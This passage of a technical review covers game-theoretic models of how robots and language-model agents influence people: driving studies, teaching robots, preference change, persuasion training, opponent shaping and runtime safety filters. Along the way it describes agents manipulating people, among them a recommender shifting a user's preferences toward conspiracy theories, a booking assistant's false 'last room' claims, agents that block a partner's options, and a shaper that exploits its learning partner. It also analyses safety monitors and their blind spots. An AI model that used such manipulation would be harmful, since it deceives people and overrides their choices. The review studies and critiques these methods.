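$$\phi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a^M_t, a^H_t, \phi_t).$$

At each step, the model and the planner work as follows:

1. The person acts on the physical situation and their current strategy.
2. Their strategy changes in response to the car, in the way that the rule prescribes.
3. The rule itself may change, typically only after many encounters.
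4. The car observes the positions and the person's action, and updates its probabilities for $z$ and $\phi$.
5. The planner chooses the car's next action for its expected effect on the total reward, including the effect on later encounters.

The planner treats $(s, z, \phi)$ as a single state but can observe only $s$. Control theorists call this a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*. An action can be useful because it moves the cars, changes the person, or reveals something about the person.

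The earlier merge game shows why the slower quantity matters. The car's penalty is 1 if it cuts in and the driver eases off, 10 if it cuts in and the driver holds their speed, and 3 if it stays in its lane. Suppose the car meets the same driver 30 times. The driver eases off at first, but after two cut-ins in a row, they hold their speed until the car has stayed in its lane once.

| What the planner expects | What the car does | Car's total cost |
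| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver always eases off | Cuts in every time | 282 |
| The driver does what they did at the last cut-in | Cuts in three times, then always waits | 93 |
| (No attempt at influence) | Always waits | 90 |
| The driver's rule changes as described | Cuts in twice, waits once, and so on | 50 |

Both planners with a wrong model do worse than a car that never tries to influence anyone. The planner with the right model saves 40 compared with always waiting, but the saving comes entirely from the driver, who loses 2 by easing off on each of 20 occasions.

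The first two rows correspond roughly to the two families of methods that Sagheb and colleagues derive as simplifications of their model. For the leader-follower planner, they set $z$ equal to the car's planned actions and drop $\phi$. The car has access to its plan, so nothing remains hidden from it, and the driver gives the best response to that plan. This derivation requires changing the general model so that the driver can respond to planned actions, because people in that model see only what the car has already done.

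*Latent-strategy methods* keep $z$ but hold $\phi$ fixed. From past encounters, they learn a compressed description of the partner's strategy and how it changes between encounters. They then plan from a single best guess of $z$ and $\phi$, as if the true values would soon be revealed anyway, so they have no reason to probe. In the second row of the table, the car never cuts in again after the driver blocks it once, so it never finds out that the driver has relented.

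### Can the influence last?

In simulation, the full planner did better than both simpler kinds of planner. One test used simulated drivers who began as followers, became leaders if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the full planner slowed these drivers more than the leader-follower planner did (t(99) = −10.7) and had fewer collisions (t(99) = −16.0). But its $\phi$ represented whether the driver was leading or following, so it was designed to track the kind of change that the drivers had been programmed to make.

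Three other simulations compared the full planner with a latent-strategy method. In one, a robot chases somebody who hides at a different point on a circle each time. The full planner learned to trap this person at the top of the circle, whereas the latent-strategy method had to start learning again whenever the person changed how they chose a hiding place.

The first study with people used a cheaper approximation. Eleven participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each met two versions of the drone 25 times. One used the leader-follower planner. The other planned only one belief update ahead and received a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about its reward:

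$$\lambda H(\phi_{t+1}) + \text{task reward}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the person's belief about the drone's reward, and $H$ is again entropy. Sadigh and colleagues had instead rewarded their cars for becoming less uncertain about the driver. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding from far away and yielding only at close range.

The unpredictable drone spent less time backing away from people (t(327) = 13.0, p < 0.001). This is an imperfect measure of influence, because the time also depends on the distance at which the drone backs away. The leader-follower drone backed away more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), so its influence didn't clearly fade.

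In the second study, 20 people drove alongside three simulated cars, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the leader-follower planner, one added random noise to that planner's actions, and one used the full model. In both settings, people made less progress with the full model's car than with either of the others (p < 0.001). The full model's car also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car.

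Sagheb and colleagues conclude that only the full model maintained its influence. The plots and example paths support this, but the statistical tests compare averages over all encounters and don't test for a trend. The tests also seem to treat the 600 encounters per condition as independent observations, although they came from only 20 people, which makes the p-values too small.

Participants rated the full model's car as less predictable than the other two, including the one with random noise, and said they had changed their own driving more. The influence may have lasted partly because people couldn't work out what the car would do. That would be troubling, because road safety depends on drivers being able to anticipate one another. The participants' scores also depended on their progress, so a car that kept slowing them down lowered their scores.

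### The price of the richer model

Sagheb and colleagues used a solver that samples possible values of the hidden quantities and simulates what could follow from each. It gives good approximate solutions for small problems but suffers from the curse of dimensionality in larger ones, especially with several people. If a planner distinguishes ten strategies and ten rules, there are 100 combinations for one driver and a million for three. All the experiments had one robot and one person.

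The designer also has to supply the possible rules and the function $g_l$ that moves a person from one rule to another. In the merge example, suppose the driver relents only after the car has waited three times in a row. A car that kept cutting in twice and waiting once would then incur a total cost of 212 instead of 50. A planner could learn that the driver is less forgiving than expected only if its designer had included such drivers among the possibilities.

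The model moves the static assumption up a level. The person's strategy and rule can both change, but $g_l$ stays the same. A driver who noticed that the car always waits after two cut-ins might decide never to yield to it again. A fixed $g_l$ would not capture this change unless it already allowed for such a discovery.

### Learning how a robot moves

A designer can narrow the problem by modelling one particular thing that people learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, did this for people who steer an unfamiliar robot arm. An operator may not realise at first that the arm lags in one direction. Their understanding of the arm, $\theta$, improves with what they see and do:

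$$\theta_{t+1} = f_L(\theta_0, x_{0:t+1}, v_{0:t}).$$

Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate $f_L$, using recordings of people learning to control the arm, rather than choosing a learning rule for it. They sought the network weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Finding these weights directly would take far too much computation, because the operator's policy changes whenever $\theta$ does, and computing each new policy means solving another planning problem.

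A linear-quadratic approximation makes this manageable. For any $\theta$, a Riccati equation for a single decision maker gives the operator's best action, and the probability of every other action then has a differentiable formula. The approximation also assumes that operators plan as if the robot applied no force, so the modelled person can't suspect that the robot is teaching them.

The robot can use $f_L$ to plan changes in the operator's understanding as well as the arm's position. Suppose an operator believes that a push of 1 moves a cart by 1, when it actually moves it by 0.5. After each push, they adjust their estimate by half the difference between the movement they expected and the movement they saw, so it falls to 0.75 after one push and 0.625 after two. But if the robot cancels the first push completely, the operator sees no movement and their estimate falls to the correct value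 of 0.5 after one push.

The machine teaches the truth faster by exaggerating the error. But if the person learns faster than the machine assumes and closes four fifths of the gap, the same lesson lowers their estimate to 0.2, further from the truth than the 0.6 they would have reached without teaching.

Tian and colleagues collected recordings from 12 people and tested the teaching robot on 10 others, who steered the arm around four targets with hand gestures. The robot controlled half of the movement. It exaggerated the arm's bias at the beginning, and people's own commands became closer to the ideal than when they learned without help (F(1, 19) = 12.9). Yet they didn't feel they had performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). Each trial lasted only about a minute, which may be too short for people to notice an improvement. The result also means that asking people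 may not reveal whether a machine has changed how they act.

### When both sides are learning

In the robot arm example, the arm already had a model of its own physics, and the operator learned those physics from it. In driving, each side has to learn about the other. A common shortcut is to assume that the other player already knows everything about you, which distorts what you learn from them.

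In the cart example, suppose the machine and the person both have a weight of 1 on effort, but the person thinks the machine's weight is 3. The person therefore expects little help and pushes by 3/7. If the machine assumes the person knows its true weight, it attributes this hard push to a lower weight on effort and infers that the person's weight is 2/3. If it accounts for the person's mistaken belief, it infers the correct weight of 1.

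*PACE* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) builds this correction into linear-quadratic games in which neither player knows the other's costs. Each player estimates the other's cost function and simulates the other's evolving estimate of its own cost function. It adjusts both estimates to reduce the gap between predicted and observed paths, then solves the Riccati equations again for a new policy. If both players start from the same guesses and know each other's learning rules, each can track the other's estimate exactly, which avoids an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

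The estimates provably converge if the players learn slowly enough, start from guesses that keep the system stable, and keep it moving enough to reveal their costs. In 500 simulations of a driver and a machine sharing a steering wheel, both players' estimates always reached at least 80 percent of the true values. With the usual shortcut, 85 percent of the runs failed to converge, and the steering could become unstable.

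*Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to games that aren't linear-quadratic, using the iterative approximation described earlier. Soltanian and Zhang simulated 300 encounters between two cars at an intersection. Neither car was given the weight the other placed on keeping a safe distance.

| How each car treats the other | Collisions | Average crossing time | Average control effort |
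| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As already knowing its costs | 13 | 1.593 s | 4.92 |
| As learning its costs | 4 | 1.599 s | 4.86 |
| As learning, with a bonus for revealing its own costs | 0 | 1.499 s | 5.44 |
| As the worst case within a known range | 2 | 1.651 s | 6.23 |

The bonus in the third row works like the teaching term of Li and colleagues, except that both cars teach and learn. The cars controlled their speed more actively, but they crossed sooner and never collided. With a smaller bonus, there was still one collision.

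In these games, the "driver" was a second copy of the program. Two companies could agree on a learning rule for their cars, but nobody can look up a human driver's learning rule or starting guess. In a simulated lane merge, the method tolerated errors of up to 70 percent in the assumed starting guess, but estimates began to diverge with larger errors. Soltanian and Zhang suggest that a network like the one Tian and colleagues trained could supply the missing learning rule for human drivers.

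### Learning influence from recordings

An agent can also learn to influence people without the dynamic game, the cost function or the learning rule. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook soups together. In the test games, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it or, in another version, if it contained only tomatoes. The partners didn't know about the bonus, so the agent had to get them to earn it without telling them.

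For every action in every situation, the agent learned a number $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect afterwards. Suppose that in one recording a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter, where nobody uses it. In another, somebody notices a plate close by, picks it up and serves a soup. From the second recording, the agent learns to assign a high value to situations in which a plate lies next to the partner. It then learns to value putting a plate there, even though no player in the recordings did so on purpose. The training method also lowers the values of actions that rarely appear in the recordings, because the agent can't check its guesses about them.

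The trained agent put plates down beside its partner, who then stopped what they were doing and served the soup. Ten people played with this agent and with several others. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with this agent averaged about 220 points when the partner's deliveries counted double, roughly 50 percent more than teams whose agent was trained with the next best method. When there was a tomato bonus, they averaged about 165 points, around twice as many as the other teams.

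A second agent also inferred the partner's strategy $z$ from their recent moves. If the partner was heading for the onions, the agent blocked them until they turned to the tomatoes, and then it went back to cooking. An earlier latent-strategy method, LILI, assumed that a partner's strategy changes only between games, and it learned by practising with scripted partners. The new agent responded to changes within a game and outscored a version of LILI that Hong and colleagues adapted to use recordings.

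When paired with a program that always went for the onions, all of the agents scored about the same, which suggests that the extra points with human partners came from a change in what the people did. The blocking may not have been a new idea, though, because in this version one player in each recorded pair had known about the bonus and had a reason to try to influence the other.

Blocking the onions takes a choice away from the person instead of making one easier, as putting a plate within reach does. Micah Carroll, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the study, told Science News Explores that it would be worrying if an AI blocked access to places or information in the same way. He added that people don't yet have good ways of specifying which kinds of influence they accept. The study's method can't help with this because, unlike a game, it includes no cost function for the person,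 so it can't be used to tell whether the influence left them worse off.

### When the person comes to want something else

In an ordinary dynamic game, each player's cost function stays the same throughout. If a driver who used to hate delays stops minding them, a planner that models the driver with a fixed cost function can account for the change only as an error or a change in the driver's beliefs. A steering assistant like Varga's can keep re-estimating the driver's cost function, but it doesn't plan for the possibility that its own actions will change that function.

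An apparent change of goal is sometimes better interpreted as a change of belief. In one simulation by Tian and colleagues, a person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one has room. A robot whose model of people includes learning pushes firmly towards that tray early on, and the person adopts it as their goal. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the person may have wanted a tray with room all along and changed only their choice of tray. A robot that observes only the person's movements may not be able to tell a new goal from a new belief. Tian and colleagues tested such changes of goal only on simulated people, and assumed that the robot's choice of tray was correct.

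Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow the preferences themselves to change. The state includes a quantity $\theta$ that determines how the person evaluates events, and the machine's actions can alter it. The value of an event therefore depends on $\theta$, so the designer must decide whether to use the person's evaluation from before, during or after the change.

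In the main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would rate seeing them at −100, but once he has seen them, he believes them and rates seeing more at +100. Suppose that the system shows them three times, and that showing nothing would have scored zero.

| Preferences used as the standard | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
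| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Bob and the system are the same across the rows. The influence was very bad by his earlier preferences but good by his later ones. The question of which preferences to judge by would also arise if a car kept slowing down an impatient driver until they came to prefer a slower journey.

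Carroll and colleagues give two reasons against always using a person's earlier preferences, even though a machine could then gain nothing by making people easier to please. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and pull him back if he starts to doubt. In the second case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he becomes one. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he is.

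How far ahead the machine plans also matters. If it adds up Bob's ratings at each moment, showing him the theories becomes worthwhile only from the third time onwards, so a planner that looked only one or two steps ahead would not start. The planner of Sagheb and colleagues looks across many encounters, which could make such slow changes worthwhile. Planning further ahead can also discourage influence if the planner then counts later losses. Misleading headlines attract clicks today but make readers trust the site less, much as repeated cut-ins make a driver stop yielding.

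Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a machine's behaviour when preferences can change, and find that each one either permits influence that seems clearly wrong or rules out too much. The most cautious standard accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. That seems right for him, but it could also stop a tutor from encouraging a pupil who hates mathematics and would later be glad to have learned it.

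The numbers for Bob and the pupil could be identical, with −100 for each lesson at first and +100 once the pupil has come to enjoy them. A planner that has only these numbers couldn't tell the two cases apart. Carroll and colleagues note that, in their own examples too, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable.

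## Carrying the games over to language-model agents

A car influences a driver through its movements, while a language-model agent influences people mainly through what it writes. Such an agent is built on a large language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment (*token*) at a time. A conversation also has players who take turns and costs that build up, so in principle it is a dynamic game. But the earlier methods work because carts and cars have simple physics and because somebody wrote down the costs, and most conversations have neither simple dynamics nor written-down costs.

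### A conversation as a dynamic game

Suppose an assistant on a travel site helps a customer book a hotel room, and the company has trained it to earn commissions.

| Part of the game | Merging car | Booking assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Positions and speeds | The conversation so far, the rooms available, what the customer wants and believes |
| Action | Steering and acceleration | A message, or a command to the booking system |
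| Machine's cost | Lost time, near-collisions | Missed commissions, bad ratings |
| Person's cost | The same, with other weights | Price, time, a room they regret |
| Machine's belief | Whether this driver will make room | The customer's budget |
| Person's belief | Whether the car will force its way in | Whose interests the assistant serves |
| Human model | The driver's best response to the car's plan | A predicted reply to each possible message |

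If the assistant writes that only one room is left and the customer books at once instead of comparing prices, the assistant has influenced the customer in Sagheb and colleagues' sense, whether or not the statement is true.

*IB-RL* (2026) gives a formal version for two negotiating language models. Each privately knows its own payoffs, and the state is the transcript $h$, which changes when the next message $a$ joins it:

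$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t).$$

Both players see the transcript exactly, so there is no sensor noise, and all the uncertainty is about the other player. The transcript also removes a limitation of linear-quadratic games, in which a driver responds to the eleventh bluff the same way as to the first. A customer can remember that the assistant has already announced the "last room" twice. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) likewise defines policies over an agent's full history of observations, actions and rewards. However, keeping the full history means that the state grows with every message.

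### Which assumptions carry over?

The assumption of smooth motion in a few variables does not hold for language models. The Llama 3 models choose from 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10¹⁰² possible 20-token messages. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to list. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) calls traditional search and tables intractable for this reason.

Derivatives don't help much either. The leader-follower planner for cars uses how the driver's response changes when the car steers slightly further left. A message can't be adjusted in such small steps, and adding the word "not" can reverse the reply. Language models convert text into numbers, which a computer can differentiate. But in a driving experiment described below, a scene with three physical variables became an input of 370 × 1,024 numbers, or about 379,000, far more than the linear-quadratic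 solvers could handle.

The games are easier to carry over to narrow tasks. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a platform on which language models play against each other, distinguishes all the text a model could write from the moves the game's software accepts. If only a vote or a price counts as a move, there may be few enough moves to work with.

Designers can approximate the person's cost function in a narrow task, for instance by telling each player in a trading game what the goods are worth to them. In open conversation, designers would have to guess the cost function, and it may change during the conversation. *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation* (2026) lets payoffs depend on the history of the interaction, which is more realistic but gives designers much more to specify.

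A language model's cost function is also less clear than that of a car, whose planner minimises a formula in its code. The model's behaviour comes from several rounds of training with different objectives and from its *prompt*, the text it receives as input. Developers can train it on one reward for one task, as in *IB-RL*, but this doesn't guarantee that it will play a best response.

The leader and follower roles carry over better, because speakers usually take turns and read each other's messages before replying, which makes the order of moves clearer than in a merge. But whoever follows at one turn leads at the next. The assistant leads the whole conversation only if something binds it to a policy, for instance if the company has programmed it never to offer a discount.

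Common knowledge of the costs is the hardest assumption to defend. The customer doesn't know how the company trained the assistant, and the assistant doesn't know the customer's budget. Each may also reason about what the other believes, which leads to the endless series of beliefs about beliefs described earlier. *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration* gives each agent a single estimate of every other agent's abilities, such as logic or empathy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single estimates are easy to compute with, but a planner that treats them as certain assigns no value to asking a question just to learn more.

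### Equilibria over a short list of instructions

We can still compute equilibria if the players choose from a short list of actions. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) does this for pairs of language models that debate, schedule meetings or trade fruit. Each action is an instruction, such as to use one of four tones or to argue from logic, character or emotion. The model then writes a message that follows the instruction. When the conversation ends, another language model reads it and assigns the payoffs.

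The result is a finite tree of instructions and replies. A standard solver finds a strategy by repeatedly calculating how much each player would have gained by choosing differently. Across 200 generated games, a player who followed the solver instead of writing without instructions gained an average of 0.106 in debates (which are scored 0 or 1), 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in trading. When both players followed the solver, they could gain only 0.024 in debates, 0.010 in scheduling and 0.009 in trading by switching strategies, so the strategies were close to an equilibrium of the simplified game.

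The link between that game and the conversation is looser. All the players were language models, and when Gemp and colleagues checked 100 of their debate messages, a separate model rated the requested style as the most likely one in only 75. The solver also compares only the instructions on the list. It can find that an assertive tone works, but not that a particular false claim about the fruit would work better. Another version of the method generates new instructions and keeps the ones that do well, so it could produce an instruction to be "sycophantic" that nobody had listed.

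*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) automates the step before this. Its system turns a written description of a game into a game tree, for which existing software can compute Nash equilibria. This is useful if the rules can be written down, but nobody can do that for most conversations.

### The human-AI game

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, keep the full conversation and avoid having to predict it by looking for a policy that keeps the person safe whatever the person does, within limits that the designers set. Safety means never violating the person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. These needs are hard constraints, separate from the system's other goals.

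The full state consists of the world, the AI system's internal state and the person's beliefs and intentions. The system can't observe all of this, so it plans with its own internal state $z$, such as the numbers into which a language model has encoded the conversation. The value of the game is

$$V(z) = \max_{a^M} \min_{a^H \in \hat{A}(z)} \min\left\{\, \ell(z),\; \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right] \right\}.$$

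The margin $\ell(z)$ is negative if the system estimates that the person may have come to harm, and $z'$ is the system's next internal state. The set $\hat{A}(z)$ contains everything the designers think a person might do in this situation. If $V(z)$ is zero or more, some policy avoids harm from then on. The structure comes from the kind of safety game used in *Deception Game*, which both researchers also worked on, but $z$ replaces the positions and explicit probabilities.

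In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells them to take a bowl. If $\hat{A}$ includes taking a metal bowl and microwaving it straight away, the value after that message is negative. If the child is certain to wait for the next message, the first message is safe because the chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of. Telling the child to take a microwave-safe bowl is safe only if the designers assume the child will pay attention to that detail. Without limits on what the child might do, almost any cooking advice is unsafe, but the guarantee doesn't cover real children if those limits are too narrow.

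A system that only avoided harm would be useless, so Bajcsy and Fisac propose using the safety policy as a backup. An ordinary model proposes each message, and a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the person safe afterwards. If not, the backup chooses the message instead. They prove that this filter prevents failures if the conversation starts in a safe state, the monitor predicts correctly and the person stays within $\hat{A}$.

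The theorem covers only failures that the system can recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that writes something racist and doesn't detect the effect on the reader. The theorem's conditions could hold throughout that conversation.

They also expect worst-case planning to make manipulation harder, because the system doesn't need to predict which replies are likely. This seems partly right, since a list of everything customers might do is less useful for exploiting their fear of missing out than a good prediction of what they will do. But the planner still favours messages that leave the person with fewer dangerous options, and the equation doesn't penalise false messages. A frightening lie that kept the child out of the kitchen could count as an excellent move, unless the designers treated deception itself as a harm.

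The paper is a research proposal. Its only evidence about language models is a few examples of GPT-4 judging whether a situation was hazardous.

### A driving adviser that can only talk

A later team that included both researchers turned part of the proposal into an experiment. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model to keep a simulated car safe. In one test, the model could only advise the driver.

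The car moves at 10 metres per second along a track with two obstacles. Every half second, the adviser writes a sentence and the driver then steers left, right or straight ahead. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end without hitting anything or leaving the track. The driver is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights stay fixed. It has two personas. The ordinary driver has no special instructions, while the stubborn driver follows advice only if it sounds very urgent and otherwise chooses a different manoeuvre.

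If $m$ is the adviser's message and $\pi_H$ is the driver's policy, the car's state changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi_H(s_t, m_t)).$$

The driver is part of the system that the adviser controls, so this is a planning problem with one player, as in Losey and Sadigh's model of a trusting person. The problem no longer includes a worst-case person, so a policy that works for this driver is not guaranteed to work for any other.

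During training, the adviser learned to estimate, for each token it might write next, how close the car would later come to failure. It could choose only tokens that were likely under the original language model, because training on safety alone tends to produce gibberish. The table gives the share of runs in which the car reached the goal safely.

| Arrangement | Ordinary driver | Stubborn driver |
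| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver alone | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained adviser, speaking only when it predicts danger | 64.2% | 41.6% |
| Untrained adviser, speaking at every step | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained adviser, speaking at every step | 84.9% | 53.3% |

The adviser's prompt contained the correct manoeuvre, which a separate controller had computed from the car's exact position, so the adviser did not have to work out how to steer. The prompt that Pandya and colleagues print for the stubborn driver also specifies that this driver listens only to urgent advice. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can phrase a known answer so that the driver acts on it.

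Training had little room to improve results with the ordinary driver. The separate controller reached the goal in 85.2 percent of runs when it steered the car itself, and the untrained adviser nearly matched that by passing on the controller's choice of manoeuvre. Training helped more with the stubborn driver. In one run, the trained adviser stressed the danger of an obstacle and put the safe manoeuvre in capital letters. The stubborn driver still failed in 46.5 percent of runs, although the adviser had both the right manoeuvre and the rule for getting the driver to listen.

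To make the stubborn driver obey at every step, the adviser has to call everything urgent. Repetition doesn't make the simulated driver less responsive, but a person who heard two urgent warnings a second on an empty road would probably soon ignore them, much as people stopped yielding to the car that kept cutting in. Speaking only when there is danger should help, but an adviser limited in this way still intervened in 62 percent of steps with the ordinary driver and 72 percent with the stubborn one.

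None of this work involved human participants. The method also needs a simulator in which the adviser can cause harmless crashes and learn from them. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many other uses of language models have no reliable simulator.

### Training a leader instead of solving for one

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, also rely on training, but keep the roles of leader and follower. They study games such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team and everyone talks before voting somebody out. They consider equilibria of the whole game over free language impossible to compute in practice, so they treat each turn as a small game in which the current speaker leads and the next speaker follows. Training works like this:

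1. A large language model drafts a message. It also writes three replies that it would like to get from the next player and three that it wouldn't.
2. A smaller model rewrites the draft in eight ways.
3. Another model stands in for the next player and computes how probable each of the six replies is after each rewrite.
4. The training makes the smaller model more likely to produce rewrites with high scores.

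If $r_k^+$ are the welcome replies and $r_k^-$ the unwelcome ones, the score of a message $m$ is

$$R(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(r_k^+ \mid m) - \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log P(r_k^- \mid m).$$

This objective differs from a Stackelberg leader's. If a rewrite doubles the probability of a welcome reply, the score rises by 0.69, whether the probability goes from 10 to 20 percent or from one in a million to two in a million. A Stackelberg leader would value the first change far more, and would weigh each reply by its effect on the outcome. The follower also has no cost function here, and planning stops after one reply. The method trains a persuasive speaker but does not find an equilibrium, even for the small game.

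When Zhang and colleagues added the rewriting step to the strongest existing Werewolf agent, its win rate over 500 matches rose from 38.6 to 44.7 percent. In Avalon, a similar game, the best agent's win rate rose from 57.4 to 61.3 percent. Rewarding the model only for avoiding unwelcome replies had almost no effect, perhaps because making three particular sentences less likely still leaves many other bad ones. Most tests involved only language models, though 16 volunteers also played Werewolf with the agents.

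Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, takes the opposite approach and defines an equilibrium without computing one. Each player chooses a prompt for its own language model. The leader's prompt $x$ produces a random message $m$. The follower reads the message and chooses a prompt $y$, which produces a random action $d$. With $r_L$ and $r_F$ as the players' rewards, an equilibrium requires

$$y^*(m) = \arg\max_y \mathbb{E}\left[r_F(m,d) \mid m, y\right], \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x \mathbb{E}\left[r_L(m,d) \mid x, y^*\right].$$

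This is the same nested problem as the car's, except that the players choose prompts instead of steering. A prompt can describe inattention or a bias, so the follower need not reason perfectly. If both players chose from short lists of prompts, a computer could solve the game by working backwards from the follower's choice, but it would have to sample many messages and replies to estimate each payoff. Zhu's worked example assumes the probabilities, and no people took part.

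Zhu also covers leaders who don't know how the follower responds. Such a leader picks a model of the follower from a family of models. In equilibrium, the leader's prompt is the best one under this model, and no model in the family fits the follower's real responses better. But the model only has to fit responses to the messages the leader actually sends.

Suppose customers accept 50 percent of the booking assistant's offers when it writes briefly and would accept 70 percent if it gave more detail. If the assistant expects 50 percent for brief messages and 40 percent for detailed ones, it will write only brief messages, and the results will match its expectation. This satisfies Zhu's definition, although the assistant is wrong about detailed messages and will never send one that could correct the error. The same thing happened with the car that never cut in again after a driver blocked it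 once.

### Steering how another agent learns

A leader can also try to influence how the follower learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, played simple games by each answering with a single token, such as "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect.

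One copy was an ordinary learner, which adjusted its weights after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The other, the *shaper*, adjusted its weights only after 100 rounds, when its partner had already learned from five batches of play, so the shaper's total reward depended on how its play had affected its partner's learning. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes, but a control experiment showed that extra information about past rounds alone didn't produce the effect. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

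| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, yet the shaper's partner ended up with 0.10 because it kept cooperating. In matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, the partner could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by choosing at random. The shaper therefore led a weak learner into policies that any player capable of a best response would abandon. These two results are weak evidence about influence over a competent partner.

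In Chicken, the shaper's influence is closer to that of a Stackelberg leader. The shaper learned to drive straight ahead, and swerving really is its partner's best response. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier option. Ordinary learners usually failed to coordinate this way, while the shaper brought its partner to the better equilibrium every time.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained all of these policies rather than solving for them, and their study had no human participants. They point out that single-token moves leave out most of what language could add, such as signalling intentions or negotiating before a move.

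### Reducing an agent to a few facts

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) study agents that act by issuing commands to software. They discard most of the transcript and define the state as the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, which makes calculation possible again. In their main example, an agent works with files, and the questions are whether it is in a protected folder, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation and whether it has already issued a destructive command. Four questions give 16 states, and with six possible commands there are 96 combinations of state and command, few enough for an ordinary table.

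Let $D(s)$ be the commands that a filter permits in state $s$. The highest probability of irreversible harm within $k$ steps, over every agent that uses only permitted commands, is

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

The program again uses dynamic programming, calculating a command's risk from the risks of the states it can lead to. If a command leads to a state with a 40 percent risk one time in twenty, and otherwise to a state with no risk, the command's risk is 2 percent. The program removes commands from $D$ until the risk from the starting state is below a chosen limit.

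Baheri and Wei estimate the probabilities $P$ from records of past runs and plan for the worst values consistent with those records. If the records contain too few examples of a command in some state, the program plans for the worst outcome the designers listed as possible. This caution is necessary because the records can lack examples of harm. In the test, they contained no harmful sequences, and a version that used the estimates directly certified zero risk even though an adversarial agent caused harm every time.

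Because the maximum covers every agent that obeys the filter, a company can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. Baheri and Wei ran seven controllers, six of them based on language models, for 150 episodes each. The worst controller caused harm in 84.7 percent of episodes without the filter. None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter ended in harm, though the smallest model still couldn't do the task.

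The calculation is valid only if, given the yes-or-no facts and the next command, nothing else in the transcript affects the odds of what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the question about confirmation, a statistical test showed that earlier events still mattered in four of the seven combinations with enough data. Passing such a test wouldn't prove that a list of facts is adequate.

This condition is plausible for files, which respond the same way to any agent that deletes them. Baheri and Wei explicitly exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity, and people adapt in this way. Their example also treats sending a message as a single command, whatever the message says. A similar model of the booking assistant could track whether the customer had confirmed a payment, but not whether a false claim about the last room had persuaded them to confirm it. A designer could add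 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether they still trust the assistant. But each question doubles the number of states, so twenty questions give more than a million, and the company's records rarely show what a customer believed.

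## Experiments with people and language-model partners

Most of the language-model experiments in the previous section used a program in place of the person. Other researchers have run experiments with real participants, though not to test dynamic games. Their results still bear on three expectations drawn from the games: that a partner that commits will lead one that adapts, that people will respond predictably to a partner's policy, and that influence will fade as people learn what their partner does.

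### Agents that stick to their own words

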